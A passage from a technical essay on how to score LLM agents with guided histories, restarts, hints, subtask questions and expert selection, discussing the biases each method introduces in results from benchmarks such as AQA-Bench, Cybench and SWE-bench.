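| 14 | 3 | 33% |
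| 15 | 1 | 100% |

This player doesn't know binary search and learns nothing from the teacher, but its accuracy rises from almost zero to 100%, averaging about 0.11 over the step numbers. The five smallest models that Yang and colleagues tested all scored 0.09 or less, worse than a random player who uses the hints.

Breadth-first search also gets easier at the end. When only one node remains unvisited, a model that only avoids revisiting nodes must choose it. In the middle of the search, the same model can easily visit a more distant node too early.

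In depth-first search, any choice at the starting node is right because every neighbour is unvisited. When the search returns to that node, some neighbours have already been visited, so a random choice is more likely to be wrong. Chance accuracy at a given node therefore falls over time, which makes a rising accuracy curve slightly better evidence here that correct steps help.

But the mix of cases also changes in depth-first search. On the benchmark's eight-node graphs, a search that stops once it has visited every node takes from 7 moves, when the nodes form a line with the start at one end, to 13, when seven dead ends surround the start. Only graphs with many dead ends reach the last few steps, and at a dead end the only possible move is back. The late part of the curve therefore reflects a different mix of graphs as well as later decisions.

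This can't explain the rise in the number-guessing task. Some cases end early there too, but at each step the remaining cases all have the same number of possibilities left.

### Correct steps as demonstrations

Showing models solved examples of other cases can test whether they learn from correct steps, because the examples demonstrate the method without changing the state or narrowing the choices. Yang and colleagues gave models either no examples or seven in free-running tests. The number-guessing column gives their ACC measure, for which higher is better. The other two columns give the share of nodes the model never visited, so lower is better.

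| Model | Number guessing: none / seven | Depth-first: none / seven | Breadth-first: none / seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.11 / 0.12 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.00 / 0.43 | 0.25 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.39 |
| Llama2-13B-chat | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.34 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.57 |

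Among five models from 2023 and 2024, solved examples helped Gemini-Pro a great deal, made little difference to the two GPT models, and made the other two better at some puzzles and worse at others. If GPT-3.5-Turbo gains nothing from solved examples, imitation probably contributed little to its guided score of 0.68 in number guessing, unless it learns more from earlier steps in the same game than from examples of other games.

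A model can also learn a shortcut from a guided history. With a range of 1 to 15, binary search might guess 8, 4, 6 and 5, moving by 4, then 2, then 1. A model can continue this sequence without tracking the range, by halving the last jump and following the hint for the direction. The shortcut works only on the teacher's path. If the model guesses 8 and then 7, its last jump was 1, and halving that doesn't lead to the middle of the remaining numbers.

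Models imitate the form of earlier steps as well as their content. When Sinha and colleagues left the reasoning out of earlier turns, models prompted to reason soon stopped doing so, even though the instruction was still there. A guided test that supplies only actions, without reasoning, could have the same effect. The model would then answer without reasoning, and its score would be too low for reasons unrelated to the decision. A tester can check for this by comparing the length of the model's answers at early and late steps.

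### When the history contains the answer

Correct earlier steps can make a task look easy by removing the only hard decision. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this with a path-finding puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Several arms of equal length lead out from a central start node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path.

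The first move requires looking ahead, because every arm starts at the centre and only one leads to the goal. After that, each node has only one connection leading outwards, so the model can look up the next node in the list and doesn't need to know the goal until it gets there.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small models by teacher forcing on 200,000 such puzzles, until the models reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models chose the first node no better than chance. With five arms, they got it right about a fifth of the time, and they got the whole path right just as rarely. But when the researchers supplied a random first node, most models followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not the goal was there. With the correct first node supplied, a model stayed highly accurate even on paths of length 40.

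A guided test would give these models good scores. If a model guesses the first node at random and gets all later ones right, then:

| Arms | Moves in the path | Guided accuracy | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 80.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 4 | 77.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 39 | 98.7% | 50% |

In the first three rows, guided accuracy barely changes while task success falls to a fifth of its value. Lengthening the path improves guided accuracy without making the model better at planning. The chain rule from the previous section still gives the right answer, since one fifth times 1 times 1 times 1 is one fifth. Scoring the first step separately would reveal the problem, which the average hides.

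Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing caused the failure. Once a model has learned to look up the later nodes, those nodes no longer help it learn how to choose the first. In support, they report that models learned the task when they had to write the path backwards, because only one route leads from the goal to the centre. Some models also learned it when the earlier nodes of the answer were hidden during training, but only on easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan allow that other models might learn the task by teacher forcing, for example if earlier training had taught them path-finding step by step.

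The experiments used small models trained for one puzzle, so they don't show that a current agent would fail in this way. The problem with the guided score is more general, because the problem depends only on how the task divides into easy and hard decisions. If an agent has to repair a program and the teacher opens the file that contains the fault, the agent no longer has to work out where to look, and the remaining steps may be routine. Before the test, a tester can mark the decisions that need planning, then report accuracy on them separately. It also helps to occasionally supply a plausible but wrong step, along with the state it would produce, and see whether the agent turns back or follows it to the end.

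### Four versions of the same decision

A tester can find out which effects matter for a given agent by presenting the same decision in four ways. The experiment starts from free-running attempts in which the agent has already made a mistake.

| Version | Earlier steps in the history | State of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Own history | The agent's, with its errors | As the agent left it |
| Restored state | The agent's, with its errors | Correct |
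| No history | None | Correct |
| Correct history | The teacher's | Correct |

Suppose the agent's accuracy is 60% with its own history, 70% with the state restored, 76% with no history and 84% with a correct one. The differences then have the following meanings:

| Difference | Size | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Restored state minus own history | 10 points | Deciding from a good state |
| No history minus restored state | 6 points | Not seeing its own earlier steps and errors |
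| Correct history minus no history | 8 points | Seeing the teacher's steps, including any answers they contain |
| Correct history minus own history | 24 points | All of these together |

Any effect of having fewer choices left would be included in the 10 points, because the remaining choices are part of the state. The 14-point difference between the restored state and the correct history is the full effect of replacing the agent's steps with the teacher's.

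The decision has to be comparable in all four versions. Adding a bag to a booking is much the same task for a July flight as for a June one, but paying with an expired voucher is a different task from paying with a valid one. When the history is the agent's own, the tester also needs a teacher that can identify the right step from a state the agent reached by mistake.

Restoring the state without telling the agent creates the kind of mismatch that lowered success in Pakhomov and colleagues' second experiment. A short message saying that the environment has changed should reduce this problem, as long as it doesn't explain the mistake. The other versions need a neutral message of similar length.

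Removing the history can remove facts the model needs as well as errors. In a graph search, the model needs to know which nodes it has visited, so the prompt should list them. The prompts in the million-move Hanoi run also gave the model the facts it needed without the full history. The shorter context may also improve accuracy, and a tester can check this by adding irrelevant text of the same length as the missing history.

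A fifth version can give the agent the correct state and the teacher's steps from a different task, to separate the effect of seeing a demonstration from the effect of seeing the answer. Any gain over no history comes from seeing how such work is done. If the agent scores even higher with the correct history for the current task, the additional gain comes from information about that task, which may include the answer.

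If accuracy is around 75%, these comparisons need about 1,200 decisions in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same decisions in every version should reduce that number, because a decision that is hard in one version will usually be hard in the others.

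## Partial help: hints, restarts and expert choice

A tester can give partial help instead of correcting every step. The teacher can do the first part of a task and leave the rest to the agent, or the agent can take every step itself with some extra information. The score is then usually the share of attempts that reach the goal, which is easier to compare with task success than guided accuracy is.

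| Kind of help | What the agent receives | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | The first *j* steps, already done | Where in the task the agent loses its chance of success |
| Hint | The next subtask, the true state or a shorter history, at every step | Which skill holds the agent back |
| Subtask questions | Smaller questions that lead up to the final one | Whether the agent can finish once someone has divided up the work |
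| Expert choice | The best of its own proposals, picked by a person | Whether the agent ever proposes a workable step |

### Restarting after *j* correct steps

In a restart test, the teacher takes the first *j* steps and the agent attempts the rest alone. The tester repeats this for different values of *j*. Let *S*_*j* be the share of attempts that succeed after *j* correct steps. Then *S*_0 is the agent's ordinary success rate, and *S*_*T* is 1 because the teacher has taken all *T* steps.

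The figures in this table are invented. They describe an agent that has to repair a program in six steps.

| Correct steps supplied (*j*) | Last step by the teacher | Success (*S*_*j*) | *S*_(*j*−1) / *S*_*j* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 18% | |
| 1 | Reproduces the fault | 19% | 0.95 |
| 2 | Searches the code | 20% | 0.95 |
| 3 | Opens the faulty file | 80% | 0.25 |
| 4 | Writes the correction | 94% | 0.85 |
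| 5 | Runs the tests | 98% | 0.96 |
| 6 | Submits the repair | 100% | 0.98 |

Success barely changes until the teacher opens the right file, and then it rises from 20% to 80%, so choosing the file is the hard decision.

The ratio in the last column is a better guide to how hard a decision is than the size of the jump. In a task with two equally hard decisions, success might rise from 4% to 20% to 100% as help is added. The jumps are 16 and 80 points, but success rises fivefold each time.

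If the agent can never repair a mistake, the ratio equals its guided accuracy at that step. Otherwise, let *q* be its guided accuracy at step *j* and *R* its chance of success after getting that step wrong. Then

*S*_(*j*−1) = *qS*_*j* + (1 − *q*)*R*

Suppose a guided test of the same agent shows that it opens the right file only 10% of the time. Then 0.20 = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × *R*, so *R* is about 0.13. After opening the wrong file, the agent still repairs the program in 13% of attempts. Neither test measures recovery by itself, but together they give an estimate of it. (The calculation assumes that the agent is as well placed after its own correct step as after the teacher's.)

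Testing every value of *j* takes many attempts on a long task. A tester who expects a single hard decision can find it faster by restarting from the middle. If success is still low, the hard decision lies in the second half, and the tester next restarts from the middle of that half. Six restart points are enough to find one hard decision among 64 steps.

The curve can fall as well as rise. The change from *S*_(*j*−1) to *S*_*j* is the step value that He and Li estimate, applied to the teacher's step. They found that a stronger model's steps often lowered a smaller model's chance of success. A fall may mean that the teacher has started on an approach the agent can't continue. A rise can also have more than one cause, because the supplied steps both advance the task and give the agent an example to follow.

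### Restarting from the agent's own correct steps

A tester can avoid giving the agent an unfamiliar history by restarting from steps the agent took itself. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Correction to Mastery*, use this idea to train small models. The small model attempts a task, and if its answer is wrong, a larger model finds the earliest mistake and replaces only that step. The small model then continues. If it goes wrong again, the larger model corrects the new mistake, up to five attempts.

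In a later stage of training, the small model starts just before its original mistake. It gets the largest reward for a correct final answer. If the answer is wrong, it still gets some reward for making the larger model's correction, or a little less for only avoiding its original error.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 50.8 on eight sets of maths and factual questions, close to the 51.7 of its 72-billion-parameter teacher. Training by imitation alone gave 42.5, and ordinary reinforcement learning from the start of each task gave 48.4. The restarts may account for part of the gain, but Lyu and colleagues also changed the rewards and the earlier training examples, so these averages don't show how much the restarts contributed.

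The same restart point can help a tester tell a slip from a lasting weakness. Suppose an agent enters the wrong date and the tester runs it 100 times from just before that step. If it enters a wrong date in 5 of those runs, the original mistake was mostly bad luck, but if it does so in 90, the agent can't handle this decision. However, a tester who restarts only where agents have failed will collect unusually hard decisions, so the agent's average accuracy on them will understate its general accuracy.

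### Restarting at milestones

The milestone method also relies on restarts. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities use it when complete successes are rare. They estimate an agent's chance of completing the whole task by multiplying its chances of passing each milestone.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing each half of a task, and so a 1% chance of completing the whole. With a hundred full attempts, the standard error of the success rate is 1 percentage point. A hundred attempts at each half take about the same amount of work, but the product of the two success rates has a standard error of only 0.4 points.

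The estimate is more precise, but it can be biased. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the estimate with measured success on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and, for the easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo. They ran 100 full attempts at each task and 100 at each milestone. Each milestone attempt began from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous milestone.

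The method worked well when a full attempt counted as a success only if the agent had submitted the right value at every milestone in order. Measured success fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it fell outside the interval for seven, and the estimates were consistently too low.

The reason is similar to the problem with single reference steps. An agent that reaches the goal by a different route, or completes the milestones in a different order, succeeds in the full attempt but adds nothing to the milestone estimate. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so the bias is probably larger for open-ended work such as debugging a big program. An underestimate is particularly unhelpful in a safety evaluation because it makes the agent look less capable than it is.

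The curve of *S*_*j* avoids this bias, since the agent may finish by any route. But it doesn't solve the problem of rare successes, because the tester still has to measure *S*_0 directly.

### Hints about the plan, the state and the history

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, wanted to know which skills limit agents on long tasks. They let the agent choose every action and gave it up to three kinds of help before each one:

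- A plan hint describes a subtask that the agent can complete in one step and that leads towards the goal.
- A state summary tells the agent where things stand, for example its current position.
- A pruned history removes all earlier steps and rewrites the task as if it started from the current state.

A program computes the help only from information the agent already has, so the help replaces a skill without adding knowledge. Pruning requires the state summary, because the agent would not otherwise know what it had done. This leaves six combinations, including no help.

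The tests used three simple environments. In ListWorld, the agent deletes items from a list until it matches a target. It identifies each item by its position, which changes after every deletion, and it must work from left to right. In TreeWorld, it looks for a node with a given value by asking for the children of nodes it has found. In GridWorld, it moves across a square board to a goal while avoiding holes. ListWorld had 3,000 tasks with 2 to 20 deletions, TreeWorld had 2,400 with 5 to 60 nodes, and GridWorld had 1,300 with shortest paths of 1 to 60 moves.

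Rakhsha and colleagues mainly tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote out some reasoning before each action, but their thinking mode was off. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over all task lengths.

| Environment and model | No help | Plan | State | State and plan | State and pruning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListWorld, 4B | 12 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 29 | 30 |
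| ListWorld, 8B | 12 | 15 | 21 | 23 | 35 | 51 |
| ListWorld, 14B | 12 | 14 | 19 | 29 | 62 | 70 |
| ListWorld, 32B | 17 | 19 | 30 | 33 | 53 | 64 |
| TreeWorld, 4B | 24 | 34 | 29 | 37 | 54 | 72 |
| TreeWorld, 8B | 20 | 36 | 25 | 51 | 46 | 58 |
| TreeWorld, 14B | 63 | 81 | 85 | 96 | 79 | 87 |
| TreeWorld, 32B | 49 | 65 | 93 | 97 | 66 | 82 |
| GridWorld, 4B | 38 | 75 | 43 | 86 | 43 | 81 |
| GridWorld, 8B | 51 | 70 | 80 | 95 | 81 | 69 |
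| GridWorld, 14B | 81 | 91 | 66 | 94 | 59 | 71 |
| GridWorld, 32B | 73 | 96 | 88 | 98 | 76 | 81 |

Help usually raised success, but the most useful kind depended on the environment. Because large models have less room to improve, Rakhsha and colleagues also compared results at task lengths chosen to give similar success rates. In that comparison, pruning helped most in ListWorld, the state summary in TreeWorld, and the plan hint in GridWorld.

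These differences may partly reflect how much information each hint provided. The plan hint in GridWorld gives the agent a position to reach next, which leaves it little to decide. In TreeWorld, the plan hint only indicates whether to keep exploring or to report a node the agent has found, and the agent still has to work out which node to ask about. A larger gain from the plan hint in GridWorld therefore doesn't necessarily mean agents are worse at planning there.

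In the comparison at similar success rates, plan hints helped models of all sizes about equally, while larger models gained more from the state summary. Pruning helped the two smaller models but hurt the two larger ones on average. The table shows this harm in TreeWorld and GridWorld, but in ListWorld pruning helped every model.

Surprisingly, pruning hurts performance even though the state summary contains everything the agent needs to choose the best action. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest that in GridWorld it helps the agent to know where it has come from. An agent that misjudges a move and can't see its earlier steps may, for instance, go back and forth between the same two squares.

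The benefit of one kind of help also depends on which others are supplied. For the 8B model in ListWorld, the plan hint added only 3 points by itself but 16 points when added to the other two. A tester who tried each kind separately would have concluded that planning hardly mattered.

A hint can do serious harm. In ListWorld, GPT-4o's success fell from 68% without help to 28% with the plan hint. The hint describes the list that the agent should produce next, so GPT-4o may sometimes have taken it for the current list and counted positions in the wrong one. This would fit with its 83% success when it also received the true state. The evidence that pruning hurts larger models is mixed. Pruning lowered GPT-4o's success from 79% to 62%, which Rakhsha and colleagues treat as further evidence of harm, but raised it from 83% to 97% when GPT-4o had the plan hint as well.

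With all three kinds of help, the 4B model had the current list and was told what to do next, but it still completed only 30% of ListWorld tasks. If each deletion is equally likely to be right, an accuracy of about 87% per deletion would produce this result. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in carrying out a single instruction reliably.

### High step accuracy with almost no success

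Rakhsha and colleagues also measured own-path accuracy, which they call step accuracy. It was above 60% even where models completed almost none of the tasks.

A gap like this is normal when mistakes are permanent, as in ListWorld. An agent with 60% accuracy at each step would complete a 20-deletion task about four times in 100,000.

Step accuracy is hard to interpret after a permanent mistake. Rakhsha and colleagues count an action as right if at least one optimal strategy would choose it. Once the agent has deleted an item it needed, every strategy fails, so this definition doesn't determine which later deletions are right. Testers need an extra rule for these states, just as they do for the booking agent on a page of July flights.

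### Subtask questions

In Cybench, the help comes as a series of questions. Zhang and colleagues report three scores:

- Unguided performance is 1 if the agent solves the task without the questions, and 0 otherwise.
- Subtask-guided performance is 1 if the agent answers the final question after working through the earlier ones, and 0 otherwise.
- Subtask performance is the share of all the questions that the agent answers correctly.

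An agent that gets four of five questions right, including the last, scores 0.8 for subtask performance and 1 for subtask-guided performance. If it misses only the last question, it still scores 0.8 for subtask performance but 0 for subtask-guided performance.

Subtask performance resembles guided accuracy, but nobody restores the environment between questions. The agent continues from wherever it is, with its own earlier work in memory, and a later question may reveal an answer it missed. The questions also show the agent how someone who knew the solution divided up the work, which is help that a human accomplice without the solution might not be able to give.

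These results are from 2024, with one attempt at each of 40 tasks:

| Model | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Subtask performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
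| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70b Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

The questions made surprisingly little difference to the final result, and three models did slightly worse with them. One task is worth 2.5 points, so most of these changes amount to one or two tasks. Even Llama 3.1 405B's gain of three tasks is weak evidence that the questions helped. If its two results differed only on those three tasks, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

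The action limits also differed. The agent had 15 actions for the whole task without questions, and five per question with them. A task with five questions therefore allowed 25 actions, but only five for the last question, so an agent could do worse with questions because it ran out of actions near the end.

The model with the highest subtask performance, o1-preview, answered nearly half of the questions but solved only a tenth of the tasks in either mode. A tester needs to publish both subtask and unguided performance to show that a model can do many parts of the tasks but rarely finish one.

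When the agent had three attempts at each task and only the best one counted, guidance sometimes had a larger effect. In one version of the agent software, guidance raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 20.0% to 27.5%, and the model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. The human teams had no questions to guide them, so that time isn't a fair measure of what the agent achieved.

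### Expert choice among proposals

Some tasks have no clear milestones, and sometimes an agent can't pass a milestone at all. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed expert best-of-*N*. At each step, the agent generates *N* proposals, and the tester ranks them by the probability the model gives them, highest first. An expert goes down the list and takes the first one that seems likely to make progress. The agent never receives an idea it didn't produce, so a successful run shows that it can propose every step of a solution, but not that it would choose those steps unaided.

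One can measure the help in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among four proposals carries at most 2 bits, because log2(4) = 2. Ten such choices carry at most 20 bits, which is enough to pick out one of about a million (2^20) possible sequences of choices.

If the four proposals are independent samples from the model, an agent acting alone effectively picks one of the four at random each time. Its chance of making all ten of the expert's choices is 1/4^10, or about one in a million. Its unaided success rate could be that low, or far higher if other proposals would also have worked.

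Phuong and colleagues count the help differently. According to Højmark and colleagues, choosing the proposal in position *i* costs log2(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, which gives the estimate

Pr(success) ≈ 1/(*i*_1(*i*_1 + 1)) × 1/(*i*_2(*i*_2 + 1)) × … × 1/(*i*_*k*(*i*_*k* + 1))

for *k* choices. The factors for positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20, and over an endless list they add up to 1, so they work as a set of probabilities. Over ten steps, the two ways of counting give very different results:

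| Expert's choice at every step | Bits in total | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four, counted as 2 bits | 20 | 1 in a million |
| First on the list | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Second on the list | 25.8 | 1 in 60 million |
| Fourth on the list | 43.2 | 1 in 10 trillion |

Phuong and colleagues' formula never gives a step a factor above 1/2, so even an agent whose most probable proposal is always good gets an estimated success rate below 0.1% after ten steps. Højmark and colleagues identify this as the main flaw. If almost any proposal would make progress, the expert has added almost nothing and the factor should be close to 1. On their ten tasks, the formula's estimates were consistently too low and bore little relation to the measured success rates.

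Their argument suggests asking the expert what share of the proposals would make progress, and using that share as the factor. Suppose all four proposals would make progress at nine of the ten steps, but only the third would at the remaining step. Multiplying the shares gives an estimated success rate of 1/4, while Phuong and colleagues' formula gives 1/2^9 × 1/12, or about 1 in 6,000.

However, a share based on four proposals is very rough. If one of four is good, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 80%, so a tester would need many more proposals at the difficult steps. Reading them all and predicting which will lead somewhere is slow work for the expert. An expert who recognises only the usual solution will also miss good proposals, which again makes the estimate too low.

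## Comparing models with guided scores

The model with the higher guided score doesn't always finish more tasks. In AQA-Bench's breadth-first search, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.92 and GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.88 with correct earlier steps supplied. When they worked alone, GPT-3.5-Turbo left 11% of the nodes unvisited, while GPT-4-Turbo left almost none. The table gives this pair and two others from Yang and colleagues. ACC again counts only the steps before a model first departs from the algorithm.

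| Task | Model | Guided score | ACC, alone | Nodes left unvisited, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.92 | 0.52 | 11% |
| Breadth-first | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0% |
| Breadth-first, caves | Vicuna-13B | 0.75 | 0.06 | 64% |
| Breadth-first, caves | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.16 | 12% |
| Depth-first | Gemini-Pro | 0.94 | 0.76 | 25% |
| Depth-first | GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.94 | 3% |

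### Why the order changed

For the two GPT models, much of the reversal comes from the scoring rule. GPT-3.5-Turbo also followed the algorithm for longer when it worked alone. GPT-4-Turbo left the algorithm sooner, but this barely hurt its score. Yang and colleagues add up the share of nodes still unvisited after each move, and on a graph of 15 nodes the lowest possible total for a complete search is 91/15, or 6.07. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 6.08, so it must have reached a new node with nearly every move, though in a different order from the teacher's. The instructions asked for breadth-first order, so the guided test correctly counted those steps as wrong. But a user who only wants every node visited would still prefer GPT-4-Turbo.

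Guidance itself probably matters more in the cave version, where Vicuna-13B tied with GPT-4-Turbo. Vicuna-13B's unvisited shares totaled 11.28. Each move adds at most 1 to that total, so the model made at least 11 moves per search on average, yet it reached only about five of the 15 caves. It probably spent most of its moves revisiting caves. In the guided test, the teacher moves the model to a new cave after every such mistake.

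The teacher also gives a guided model a history with no wasted moves, while a model running alone has to work out where it has been from a record full of its own detours. The teacher decides when the task is over, too. Yang and colleagues saw weaker models end their attempts early, typically by giving an invalid answer. Such an answer can make a free-running model miss the rest of the task, but a guided model fails only that step.

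A guided test can hide or reverse the difference between models that differ mainly in how well they recover from mistakes, keep track of the task and stop at the right time. Suppose model A gets 95% of its steps right and never repairs a mistake, while model B gets 90% right but immediately repairs 80% of its mistakes, so that 98% of its steps end up right. The guided test ranks A higher, but on a ten-step task without guidance, A succeeds 60% of the time (0.95^10) and B 82% of the time (0.98^10). With these step accuracies, B does better on the full task whenever it repairs more than half of its mistakes.

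The more accurate model doesn't necessarily recover better. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) measured how well reasoning models got back on track after misleading reasoning, and found little relation to their scores when working alone. AM-Thinking-32B, the best solo model in mathematics, was second worst at recovering. The only safe check is to have the models attempt the same tasks without help.

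### Small gaps near 100%

Scores of 99.8% and 99.9% look the same on a chart, although the second model can complete tasks twice as long if neither can repair a mistake. Reporting errors per thousand steps makes the difference clearer, because the first model makes two and the second makes one.

Small differences in step accuracy can also lead to larger differences in task success on tasks of ordinary length. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) studied phone agents that propose several actions and use a second model to choose among them. Leaving out one part of the second model's training objective lowered its accuracy on recorded decisions from 91.1% to 89.0%, counting only decisions where one of the proposals matched the recording. Success on live tasks fell by 6.0 points. The larger drop isn't surprising, because the same loss of accuracy at each of ten steps would lower the chance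 of an error-free run by about eight points.

The model with the fewest errors may not be the best one to use. In the tests that Meyerson and colleagues ran before their million-move puzzle, o3-mini had the lowest single-step error rate of the proprietary models. But they projected that GPT-4.1-mini would be by far the cheapest model for finishing the puzzle, because voting could make up for its extra errors.

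### A teacher that suits one model

If the teacher is a language model, its wording and habits may help some of the models under test and hinder others. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured effects of this kind by having one model write all but the last of the assistant's turns in a conversation and another write the last. The study ran all 81 pairings of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, CoQA (questions about a passage) and Multi-IF (instructions that accumulate over three turns). It shows what can happen when a model continues from another model's history, though it isn't a guided evaluation, because nobody corrected the earlier turns.

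On Multi-IF, using GPT-5-mini's earlier turns raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate by 5.1 points and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 6.1, compared with their results after their own earlier turns, so the gap between the two changed by 11 points. On CoQA, which scores answers by word overlap, GPT-5-mini beat DeepSeek-V3.2 0.751 to 0.730 after GPT-5-nano's turns but lost 0.753 to 0.769 after Gemini 3 Flash's. With 200 conversations, that reversal could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the effect as a whole, because of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF differed from the second model's usual result at the 95% level, and chance alone would produce three or four.

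Khraishi and colleagues explain most of the variation with a simple sum:

effect of a foreign history = average effect + influence of the model that wrote it + susceptibility of the model that reads it + remainder

The first three terms account for about 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. In a guided test where all models share one teacher, the teacher's influence is the same for every model and cancels out when they are compared. The remaining variance comes from how well a particular teacher suits a particular model, and a tester can reduce it by averaging over several teachers.

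Using more outside teachers doesn't eliminate susceptibility. On Multi-IF it was +7.8 points for GPT-5-nano and −4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so histories from other models moved GPT-5-nano 12 points closer to Sonnet. Part of this shift must come from other models writing better early turns than GPT-5-nano did, which is also how guidance helps weak agents. A tester can't measure susceptibility on one benchmark and use it to correct scores on another, because its correlation between the two benchmarks was only about 0.2.

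The evidence is mixed on whether models do better with a teacher from their own family. On CoQA, swapping histories among GPT-5 models made almost no difference. On Multi-IF, GPT-5.2's turns raised GPT-5-nano's success by 10.6 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's raised it by 13.1.

Histories matter in longer work too. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had one coding agent start a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and another finish it. These are the shares of tasks solved when the stronger model of a pair started, averaged over seven points at which it handed over:

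| Weaker / stronger model | Weaker alone | Weaker finishes stronger's work | Stronger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 / Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna / Sol | 63.6% | 81.0% | 85.8% |

When the stronger model did the first part of the work, the gap between the Claude models halved and the gap between the GPT models fell from 22 points to 5. Some of the gain came from the files the stronger model had edited. When Ganz and colleagues kept those files but deleted the history, Haiku solved 60.9% and Luna 75.4%, so reading the stronger model's steps added about another five points for each.

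A poor history can also lower a strong model's score. Sol solved 83.7% of another subset of tasks alone, but only 67.5% when it took over from Luna with the full history, and 79.7% when it got Luna's files without the history. Luna's work contained mistakes, so a teacher whose steps are all correct should do less harm. Still, a tester who uses a single model as teacher cannot tell how much of the result depends on that choice. Repeating the test with a second teacher, preferably a person or an algorithm, at least shows whether the ranking stays the same.

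### Missing or foreign reasoning

A history that contains only actions is unfamiliar to a model that normally reasons before each step. The earlier experiments on agents' histories suggest that such a history can change whether a model reasons at all. Leaving out the earlier reasoning favours models that don't depend on it over models that do.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* proposes a compromise called semi-online evaluation. The history keeps the model's own action and reasoning when the action exactly matches the recorded step, and uses the recorded step otherwise. The evaluation continues to the end of the task, whereas the measure from Lu and colleagues stops at the first mismatch.

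Under the compromise, a model that matches 90% of the steps reads mostly its own reasoning, while one that matches 60% reads much less of its own. If unfamiliar histories lower accuracy, they lower the weaker model's score more, which exaggerates the gap between the two models.

Having another model write the missing reasoning is risky. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* also tested whether models could build on another model's helpful reasoning, and none scored above 10% on the maths problems shared by all the models. Some providers also don't let testers insert reasoning. The fairest option is probably to run the test twice, once supplying only actions and once adding each model's own reasoning for the steps it got right. If the two versions rank a pair of models differently, the test hasn't established which is better.

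### Hints tuned on one model

Rakhsha and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each of their environments and found that models did worse when the worked examples didn't match the format of the environment's replies. They also warn that no single prompt is likely to be best for all models and sizes. Their hints helped small and large models differently, so the choice of hint can unintentionally change the result of a comparison.

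Suppose a developer tries ten wordings of a hint on its own model, keeps the one that gives the highest score, and uses it to test every model. If wording changes a model's score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer's model will score about 3 points above its average across wordings. A rival whose scores vary with wording in an unrelated way will score about its own average, so the developer's model gains an advantage of about 3 points from the choice of wording alone.

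To avoid this, a tester can give every model the same number of tries on a separate set of tasks, or use several wordings for all models and average the results. Publishing the score for each wording also shows whether the ranking depends on one of them.

### Keeping only the tasks the teacher solved

A teacher that fails a task can't supply correct steps for it, so testers often drop the task. If the teacher is a language model, the remaining tasks suit models like it. Suppose the teacher solves 60 of 100 tasks. Model A, from the same family as the teacher, succeeds on 80% of those and 30% of the others, while model B succeeds on 60% of each group. Both models solve 60 of the 100 tasks, but A leads by 20 percentage points on the tasks that remain.

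Such a choice affected the scores in the study by Ganz and colleagues. They could compare handovers only on tasks that the first model was still working on at the switch. Haiku working alone solved 60.7% of the tasks that remained when Haiku went first, but 54.6% of those that remained when Opus went first. It trailed Opus by 18.5 points on the first set and 21.2 on the second. To keep the comparison fair, they tested every version of the handover, and both models alone, on the same remaining tasks.

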